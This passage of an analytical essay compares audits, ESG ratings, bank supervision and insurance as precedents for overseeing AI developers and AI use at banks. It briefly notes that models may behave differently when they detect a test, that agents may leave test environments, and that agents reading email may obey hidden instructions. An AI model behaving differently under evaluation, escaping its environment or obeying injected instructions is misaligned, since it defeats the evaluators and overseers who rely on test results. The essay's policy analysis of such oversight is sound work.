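Comparing certified with uncertified companies is more informative, but the results conflict. The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to apply, which probably explains some of the difference. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found the opposite for TRUSTe, a privacy seal. Sites with the seal were more than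 twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the issuer's checks were weak. A certificate is a useful signal only if it is much harder for a bad company to get than for a good one.

### When the client pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. If Andersen had objected to Enron's accounts, it would have risked losing both fees and would have been criticising arrangements its own consultants had helped design. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts.

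The best evidence on payment comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone, but it does show that auditors can report much more honestly under different terms.

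### Emissions checks and ESG ratings

An accountant can check a company's emissions at two levels. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly questions staff and looks for odd figures, then concludes that nothing suggests a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the underlying records and controls and gives an opinion that the figures are right, as in a financial audit.

Suppose a factory reports 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide but leaves out a boiler that emits another 20,000. If it also left out the boiler last year, the figure looks normal, and a limited check may well miss the error. An accountant who compares fuel purchases with the list of boilers would probably find it.

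Most companies that pay for a check buy limited assurance, which is cheaper than reasonable assurance. The SEC's climate rule would have moved the largest companies from limited to reasonable assurance over several years, and the EU has dropped its plan for a similar step. Ballou and colleagues (2018) found that companies were more likely to correct earlier figures when an outsider checked their sustainability reports, which suggests that the checks find mistakes. There is little direct evidence that reasonable assurance finds more mistakes than limited assurance, partly because few companies have bought it.

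Emissions assurance at least has an agreed quantity to check. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and each agency decides what that includes. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P correlate at about 0.92. An early version of the ESG research, with five of the agencies, found an average of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan, so the figure depends on which agencies are included.

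The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what an agency includes, measurement is how it scores each item, and weight is how much each item counts. Suppose agency A gives a company 80 for emissions and 40 for working conditions and counts them equally, for an overall score of 60. Agency B gives the same company 60 and 40 and counts working conditions three times as heavily, for an overall score of 45. B's scores would produce 50 with A's weights, so measurement accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap and weight for the other 5. If B also scored lobbying and A did not, any difference that caused would count as scope.

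In the real ratings, measurement caused 56 percent of the disagreement, scope 38 percent and weight only 6 percent. So an investor can't resolve the disagreement by choosing different weights. Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's general opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave on particular items.

Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to last, because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. Credit ratings predict whether a borrower will repay, which can eventually be checked. But agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. Before 2008, the main credit agencies gave top ratings to many of the same mortgage securities, which then failed.

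### What outside evaluators of AI developers can see

Outside evaluation of AI developers is still a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on it in specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Most evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers. Those who test a model before release usually have between a few days and a few weeks, and a developer may change the model while they are working, which can invalidate their results. (Many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such checks, so they have an interest in more of them, but they also know the work at first hand.)

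The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, includes developers' own answers about their arrangements in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 and what Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others |
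| Deepest access | A version without training to refuse harmful requests; written reasoning for testers who need it | The model without the safety filters relevant to the tester's field |
| Limit on use | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit, but capped |
| Payment | Free use of the model for testing; only METR and the two government institutes listed as having no financial ties | Pays testers, whatever they conclude |
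| Publication | Testers need approval to publish results from before release | The company publishes its own summary |

Both companies have the final say over what their own safety documents report about the tests. Two developers said the longest uninterrupted access they gave evaluators was more than two weeks and at most three. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever received a model's written reasoning, so access may have improved since then. The developers were also describing their most generous arrangement, while evaluators were describing the usual one.

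Outside testers vary in how independent they are of developers. Meta's list of outside testers included Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, commissioned no outside tests. Even evaluators that take no money depend on the developer for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to be tactful. However, METR, which took no payment, published its own account of OpenAI pre-release testing and said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

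Outside evaluations usually cover the model and rarely the company. Evaluators test whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, but they seldom check who can stop a release or whether staff respond to alarms, the step that failed at Target. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had the same gap.

Outside checks can also happen too late. One developer told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after staff across the company were using the model. The Hugging Face break-in involved an internal prototype, so a check completed just before public release could have come too late to prevent it. Another weakness is that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

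Agreed standards for independent AI evaluations barely exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published initial best practices, and a forum of evaluators founded in December 2025 has issued a first statement. Evaluation contracts are still mostly confidential and specific to each test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to get independent evaluations, but excuses them if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

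Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which would show how much an auditor had relied on the developer's word, much as the two levels do for emissions. The lowest level matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

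### Three gradings of the same developers

Outsiders also grade developers, mostly from public documents. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) scored only companies' published safety frameworks, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 100 kinds of information each company disclosed and sorted the companies into three groups.

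| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues, safety frameworks | Wan and colleagues, transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | Middle group |
| Google | C | C | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | Middle group |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | Bottom group |
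| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored | Middle group |
| Mistral | F | F | Not scored | Bottom group |

The institute's overall scores and SaferAI's percentages have a correlation of about 0.87 for the five developers that both graded. This suggests that they agree more than ESG agencies do, but the evidence is weak because five companies are very few and the two gradings are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks area.

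DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows most clearly how the two indexes differ in scope. It fails the safety index, partly because it has not published a safety framework. The transparency index groups it with OpenAI and Meta because that index also counts disclosures about training data, computing power and the like, which are weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

The two safety gradings rank Google and Meta in opposite order, though SaferAI's scores for the two are only one percentage point apart. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences between graders to scope, since other graders also count safety research and documents about particular models. Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also puts Google ahead when it grades only the frameworks. The grading methods probably matter too. SaferAI took marks off for vague wording, such as Google's promise to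 update its framework "if deemed necessary", while the institute's experts used their own judgement. The gradings also have different dates, and both companies published newer frameworks before the institute's cut-off.

As with ESG ratings, differences in weighting explain very little of this. Google has a higher grade than Meta in all six of the institute's areas, so changing the weights could not put Meta ahead.

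Many of the experts graded the same company in several areas, so their general opinion of it may have influenced their grades. Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, which may reflect better practice, a good general reputation or both. The institute could test for this influence by using separate experts for each area and hiding company names where possible.

The graders also have their own interests. SaferAI ranked G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, third of twelve after helping to write its framework, and disclosed that it had helped. The institute's indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can raise its grade a little by cooperating.

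A larger problem is that the graders can't see inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, so a developer could set its danger threshold far too high and still do well. The grades are still useful for finding missing promises. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on each criterion would score 51 percent, while the median score is 18 percent.

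### Certificates for companies that use AI

Companies that use or develop AI can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and regular reviews. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the assessor makes a shorter visit each year. Anthropic, an AI developer, announced its certificate in January 2025.

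The standard covers how a company manages AI and sets no maximum error rate for any system. A bank could follow every procedure and still use lending software that treats applicants unfairly, although the procedures should make it more likely that someone notices. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers. If the bank certifies its customer chatbot but not its lending software, an accurate certificate could mislead a customer who sees only the logo.

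This is close to a retailer's position under the card standard, so the Target precedent should apply fairly directly. By the end of 2028, at least one company will probably have disclosed a serious AI failure within a year of getting or renewing the certificate. Buyers can protect themselves by reading the scope statement and asking what the assessor tested.

### Ratings market or financial audit?

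AI audits may well repeat the problems of ESG ratings. "Safe" is as broad as "sustainable", and nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. If several firms sell overall safety opinions, they will probably disagree for the same reasons ESG agencies do. If developers can also choose their auditor, they have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

Investors rely on financial audits even though the audited companies pay for them. Auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, and investors can sue them for a careless opinion. US law has required public companies to have audits since the 1930s. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to the board's audit committee, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

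Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

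In 2024, inspectors of financial audits found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, although the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. Brundage and colleagues add that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, as at the German payments company Wirecard, and that inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes. The researchers still want a similar inspector for AI auditors.

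The two precedents, financial audit and ESG ratings, apply to different kinds of question. An auditor with enough access could establish whether a developer tested the version it released, how often agents left their test environment, and whether anyone overruled the safety staff. A second auditor could confirm the answers, so this work could develop as financial audit did. A single grade for how safe a developer is would remain closer to an ESG rating, even if the grader were honest.

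The White House Accord asks for an outside auditor or evaluator but provides no one to inspect their work, and it leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies, according to Mascellino. By the end of 2027, most signers that train leading models will probably have named an outside auditor, but there will probably still be no federal body inspecting the auditors. In financial auditing, investors got an inspector only after they lost billions at Enron, almost seventy years after the first federal audit requirement. AI will avoid that pattern if Congress creates an inspector before a major audit failure.

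## Bank supervision and insurance: turning a risk into capital and prices

A company can often choose a lenient auditor, but a bank has little say over who examines it, and its supervisor's staff return year after year. Insurers can charge a risky company more or refuse to cover it. Supervisors and insurers can both make a company pay for a risk before it causes damage.

Supervisors rarely give a new risk its own category. International rules sort most of a bank's risks into credit risk (borrowers fail to repay), market risk (investments lose value) and operational risk (staff, systems or outside events cause losses). In 2021 the Basel Committee, which writes those rules, concluded that losses from climate change fall within these categories. A flood that ruins a borrower's factory adds to credit risk, a carbon tax that depresses an oil company's bonds adds to market risk, and a flood in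 the bank's data centre adds to operational risk.

Supervisors then publish what they expect of banks, review how banks are doing and run stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. If a bank falls short, supervisors can set a deadline, impose a penalty or require the bank to hold more capital.

A higher capital requirement works roughly like a price on a risk. Suppose a bank has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. If its supervisor finds a problem and raises the bank's capital requirement by 0.25 percentage points, the bank must fund another €125 million with shareholders' money instead of debt. If shareholders expect a 10 percent return and lenders 4 percent, this costs the bank €7.5 million a year until it fixes the problem.

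### Europe's climate stress test

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its climate expectations in November 2020 and ran a stress test in 2022. According to the ECB's *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), 104 banks took part, and 41 of them projected their own losses. The scenarios included a sharp rise in carbon prices over three years, a major flood, and a severe drought and heatwave.

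About 60 percent of the banks had no framework for climate stress tests, and only 20 percent considered climate risk when granting loans. Yet almost two-thirds of their income from business customers came from industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. Around 70 percent of the emissions figures relied on proxies, according to the slides published with the results (ECB, 2022). If a bank uses an industry average as the proxy for every steelmaker, it can't tell a clean mill from a dirty one and has no basis for charging them different interest rates.

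The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion in the short-term scenarios. The ECB warned that this significantly understated the risk. The projections covered only about a third of the banks' exposures, left out recessions and knock-on effects, and relied on scarce data and crude models. The ECB also accepted the banks' own calculations unchanged. Such an uncertain figure could hardly justify a precise capital requirement, and the ECB used the results only as qualitative evidence in its annual review of each bank.

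The ECB was stricter about deadlines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | The ECB publishes its expectations |
| July 2022 | It publishes the stress test results |
| November 2022 | It sends banks letters with deadlines, the last at the end of 2024 |
| December 2023 | It orders ABANCA, a Spanish bank, to assess which climate risks are material to it |
| November 2025 | It penalises ABANCA €187,650 for missing the deadline |
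| February 2026 | It penalises Crédit Agricole, a French bank, €7.55 million for the same failure |

The penalty amounts come from Banque de France's *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on ABANCA* (2025) and Inquirer's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026). Penalties build up daily after the deadline for up to six months, according to Jones Day's *ECB climate-related enforcement*. ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations* reports that the bank was 75 days late, so it paid about €100,000 a day.

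Crédit Agricole's listed company earned about €7 billion in 2024, so the whole penalty equalled about nine hours of profit. The company has risk-weighted assets of about €400 billion. On the assumptions in the earlier example, an extra capital requirement of 0.25 percentage points would cost it about €60 million a year, eight times the one-off penalty.

Both banks paid penalties for assessing their climate risk late, not for the risk itself. A bank that had finished its assessment on time and kept lending to coal companies would have owed nothing. The pressure probably made banks take climate risk more seriously. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, has said that more than 90 percent of banks now consider themselves materially exposed to climate and environmental risks, up from about half in 2021. It is much harder to establish whether their loans have become safer.

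### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve ran a smaller exercise in 2023 with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. It told them in advance that the results would not affect capital or supervision. In one scenario, a severe hurricane struck the Northeast, and one version assumed that no insurance would pay for the repairs. The Federal Reserve (2024) reported gaps in data and difficulties with modelling, much as the ECB had. According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights*, the banks' methods also varied significantly, so their estimates are hard to compare.

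In October 2023 the three federal banking agencies issued climate risk principles for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve left an international network of supervisors working on climate risk in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. In March the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, abandoned the principles as "overly burdensome and duplicative", according to Reg Report's *OCC reverses course on climate-related principles; large banks no longer must follow* (2025). All three agencies withdrew them in October 2025, with immediate effect.

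In 2025, federal bank regulators withdrew their principles for managing climate-related financial risk, saying that existing standards already require banks to manage every material financial risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management*). The Federal Reserve's board approved the withdrawal five to two. Governor Michael Barr objected that the agencies had offered "literally no evidence to support taking this step" (ESG News, *Federal Reserve, FDIC Withdraw Climate Risk Rules for Large Banks*).

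In 2022, European banks also had a general duty to manage material risks, yet most had no climate stress test. That is fairly good evidence that a general duty doesn't get banks to examine an unfamiliar risk. A stronger argument for the agencies would be that climate risk is too small to matter to most American banks over the life of a typical loan. That may be true, but to find out, they would need an exercise like the one they have stopped running.

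The largest American banks can't ignore climate risk entirely. Several had run climate analyses before the pilot, partly to satisfy foreign supervisors, and those with European subsidiaries still answer to the ECB there.

### Cyber rules for banks and their suppliers

New York's financial regulator imposed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers in March 2017, six years before the SEC adopted its cyber disclosure rule. Companies had to appoint a security chief, control who could log in, report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify each year that they complied. In 2023 the regulator tightened the rules and required the chief executive to sign the annual statement.

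Residential Mortgage Services, a lender in Maine, was the first company to settle a case under the rules, paying $1.5 million in 2021. An intruder had entered the email account of an employee who handled loan applicants' personal data. The company neither investigated properly nor reported the breach, and New York's examiners discovered it during a routine examination more than a year later. An SEC filing would not have revealed the breach, because the company hadn't investigated it properly and so had nothing to disclose.

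The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. They must report major computer incidents, test their defences and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The most important firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. In 2024 the ECB ran a cyber stress test in which 109 banks had to assume that an attack had got past their defences and show how they would recover. Unlike the climate test, it did not require an estimate of how likely the event was, which nobody can make well for cyberattacks.

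DORA also lets supervisors oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, but they can't directly force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, a national supervisor can tell banks to stop using the service, though this would be hard to carry out if much of the banking system depended on it.

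Supervisors have required banks to hold very little capital against cyber risk. Under the international rules, a bank's capital for operational risk depends mainly on its income and, in some countries, its past losses, so a bank that replaces its weak login controls gets almost no reduction in the capital it must hold. For both cyber and climate risk, supervisors have mostly imposed procedures and deadlines, and capital requirements put almost no price on either risk.

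### AI at banks

American supervisors already had guidance on model risk that they could use for some kinds of AI. Since 2011, it had told banks to list the models they use, have someone other than the builder test them, and keep checking the results. If a lending model predicts that 3 percent of a group of borrowers will default and 6 percent do, the tester knows something is wrong. A chatbot is harder to test this way because many answers may be acceptable and its supplier may change the underlying model without the bank's involvement.

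In April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It also promises that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded systems still fall under banks' general duty to manage risk. The agencies made the same argument about climate change, and here it applies to a technology that banks are adopting quickly.

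State attorneys general objected to the federal agencies' approach and asked Congress to go in the opposite direction (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The same month, state banking regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, though mostly small ones, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for their examiners (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

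The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) instructs them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it can add to operational, compliance and credit risk. The framework suggests that banks classify systems by what could go wrong, how much authority they have and how closely people watch them. (The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's term, and discloses that the OCC prepared it with AI's help.)

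The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based program that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance is about errors in calculation, so it excludes both simple rules-based software and generative AI. The November framework also considers what a program can do, which is a better guide to the danger from an AI agent.

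The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 small refunds a day. If each approval took a minute, the bank would need about 167 hours of staff time a day, so it would probably put people on the loop. They would need an alarm and a way to stop the agent before losses grow.

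Morrison Foerster also notes that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. It mostly describes what a bank "may" do. Examiners can still use general law against a dangerous practice, but recent policies have made it harder for them to issue and escalate criticism. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap those policies because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

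Supervisors are more active in private than their documents suggest. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in their cyber defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the way supervisors usually work. An examiner's question can lead a bank to make an inventory that no rule requires.

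In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has relied on existing rules and published examples. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) describes good practice and areas for improvement, drawing partly on a programme in which firms test AI with the regulator's involvement. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the EU AI Act's duties for borrower-scoring software with banking law. It found no significant contradictions, so banks can meet many of those duties through controls they already have.

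The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has tried to give supervisors a common starting point with 12 non-binding practices. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) went out for consultation in June, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covered the finished framework in October. Four of the practices concern governance across the organisation, and six concern managing risk while a firm develops and uses AI, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

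AI supervision is therefore about where European climate supervision was in 2020, when supervisors had published their views but had not run tests or imposed penalties. A British parliamentary committee called for AI stress tests in January 2026. By the end of 2028, the Bank of England or the ECB will probably have published the results of an AI stress test, which will probably have no direct effect on banks' capital requirements. If a supervisor publicly attributed a capital requirement to a bank's use of AI, that would show that supervisors are moving faster than they did on climate or cyber risk.

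### Reaching developers through their customers

All these documents are addressed to financial firms. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design its practices for the risks of the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help institutions respond to those risks. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, cautions governments about the same risks in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). But a financial supervisor worried about a model can usually act only on the banks that use it.

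Bank supervisors can also influence AI developers indirectly, through rules on banks' suppliers. A supervisor can expect a bank to ask its AI supplier how it tests updates, to secure a right to audit the supplier, and to plan for losing the service. Four US agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). But a small bank has little bargaining power with Google or OpenAI. Even a large bank mainly wants to know whether the service will be reliable and keep its data secret, and has less reason to ask whether the developer could lose control of an experimental model.

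DORA goes further by having its supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers included Google, for its cloud business, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks often buy those two companies' models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, so a register of direct suppliers understates the developers' importance. There is perhaps an even chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will join the list by the end of 2028. Supervisors could then inspect an AI developer, but only to protect the financial firms that depend on it.

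### Cover that insurers did not mean to sell

In the simplest case, an insurer charges a company its expected loss plus a margin for costs and profit. A company with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If better login controls halve that chance, an insurer that can verify the controls can cut the yearly price by about $5,000, which gives the company a reason to install them. This works only if the insurer knows which risks it is covering, and for years many insurers did not know how much cyber risk they had taken on.

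Older property and liability policies often did not mention cyberattacks, even to exclude them. Insurers call this "silent cyber". It became expensive in June 2017, when Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and it spread far beyond Ukraine. Property Claim Services, which estimates losses across the insurance industry, put the insured damage at more than $3 billion, about 90 percent of it under policies not written for cyber risk.

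The American drugmaker Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers and claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021. An appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion required some link to military action and did not apply to malware that struck a drug company through accounting software. The trial judge also noted that insurers had left their wording largely unchanged as cyberattacks by governments became common. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

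Insurers rewrote their policies while the case was still in court. From 2020, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, made its members state whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies. Britain's insurance supervisor had been pressing for this since 2017. From March 2023, Lloyd's also required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The new wording is clearer about malware, but somebody still has to prove which government was behind an attack, and governments may take months to name the government responsible or never do so.

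Insurers also changed what companies did. After a wave of ransomware, US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers stopped covering companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which was also missing from the Snowflake accounts that attackers broke into in 2024. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than anyone has found for Item 1C. But prices have fallen since 2023, and insurers competing for customers can't demand as much of them.

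### Leaving areas exposed to fire and flood

An insurer that sells one-year policies can leave a risky area much faster than a bank with 30-year mortgages. In May 2023 State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped selling new home policies in the state. It cited wildfires, rising construction costs and the price of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In 2024 it said it would not renew about 72,000 existing policies, including many in Pacific Palisades, a Los Angeles neighbourhood that burned in January 2025.

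Climate change was only part of the reason. California's insurance regulator must approve prices, and at the time it did not let insurers base them on models of future wildfires. If an insurer expects to pay out $5,000 a year on a house but can charge only $3,000, it loses $2,000 a year by staying in the market. The state has since relaxed this rule in return for promises to cover more homes in risky areas.

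When insurers leave, someone else bears the risk. Many Californian homeowners moved to the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort that the state requires private insurers to back. It needed $1 billion from those insurers after the 2025 fires. American insurers largely abandoned flood cover much earlier, and since 1968 a federal programme has provided most of it. That programme owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, partly because for years it charged many owners too little. Low premiums help people keep their homes but also hide the danger from anyone deciding where to build.

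### AI exclusions and AI policies

AI insurance is changing in a similar way, but faster. An ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may have to pay when a company's chatbot defames someone. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a study by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The starting number was very small. The study also found significant gaps in standard policies, though Gallagher Re arranges insurance and so benefits when companies notice those gaps.

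Some insurers are now excluding AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced a very broad exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including directors' insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A broad exclusion could remove more cover than companies expect. If a manager used AI to draft a misleading statement to investors, an insurer might refuse to defend the directors in the lawsuit, even though the dispute was about the statement and not the use of AI.

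Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's that pays when a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with an audit against its own standard. This arrangement has an advantage over the audits that developers and retailers buy, because an insurer that approves a bad system may have to pay for the damage.

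That incentive stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays up to $50 million and an accident would cost outsiders $20 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $19.95 billion. This matters far more for an AI developer than for a retailer with a chatbot. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The newspaper also reported that both companies had considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. That would leave no outside insurer to check their safety.

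The cyber precedent suggests that cover for AI risks will mostly disappear from ordinary liability policies and return as a separate product with lower limits. This prediction will have been wrong if most large American companies can still buy general liability cover without an AI exclusion, at no extra charge, in 2029. Insurers might decide to treat AI errors as another cause of ordinary accidents, as they did long ago with most software.

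### A thousand policies and a few models

Insurers can manage a $500 million loss at one company more easily than a smaller loss at each of thousands of companies on the same day. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a loss in a given year. It expects ten losses, but the actual number is more likely to be far from ten if losses tend to happen together.

Let *n* be the number of policies, *p* the chance of a loss on each, and *ρ* the correlation between any two policies. The variance of a single policy's outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of each pair is *ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding these up over all the policies and pairs, and dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the loss rate. Its square root is the standard deviation:

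SD = √( [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

With independent losses, *ρ* is zero, and the standard deviation is √(0.0099/1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. If *ρ* is 0.05, which looks negligible for any two companies, the second bracket grows from 1 to almost 51, and the standard deviation rises about sevenfold, to about 2.2 percentage points.

| Number of policies | SD if losses are independent | SD if correlation is 0.05 |
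|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.03 points | 2.2 points |

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer, but here it soon stops helping. As the number of policies *n* grows, the standard deviation approaches √(*ρp*(1 − *p*)), which does not depend on *n*.

The standard deviation also does not show how losses would be spread across years. Exactly the same correlation would result if an ordinary year had about eight losses and each year had a 1 percent chance of a shared failure that caused about 231. An insurer would have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without such a failure. Its records would then show a loss rate slightly below the true one and almost no correlation, so a good claims history would reassure the insurer even though it was badly underprepared.

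If each loss costs $1 million, the insurer needs about $221 million beyond its expected losses to survive the bad year. If losses were independent, $10 million would nearly always be enough. The expected loss per customer is $10,000 in both cases, but if investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the price before expenses rises from about $10,800 with independent losses to about $27,700 with the shared failure. Some companies would not buy at the higher price. The insurer could also exclude the shared failure and keep the lower price, which is roughly what the Lloyd's war exclusions do.

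Ordinary software has already caused failures at many organizations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing hospital clinics. Companies that use AI depend on a small number of models, and a developer can change a model for all its customers at the same time. If an update makes a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email, every company whose agents use it to read email becomes vulnerable on the same day.

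Using different models reduces the correlation between losses but does not eliminate it. Suppose the 1,000 companies divide equally among three models, and only companies with the same model have correlated losses. About a third of all pairs then share a model, the average correlation falls to about 0.017, and the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, still four times the figure for independent losses. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because developers train on similar data and attacks that work on one model often work on others. Nobody has yet measured the correlation for AI losses, so 0.05 is only an illustration.

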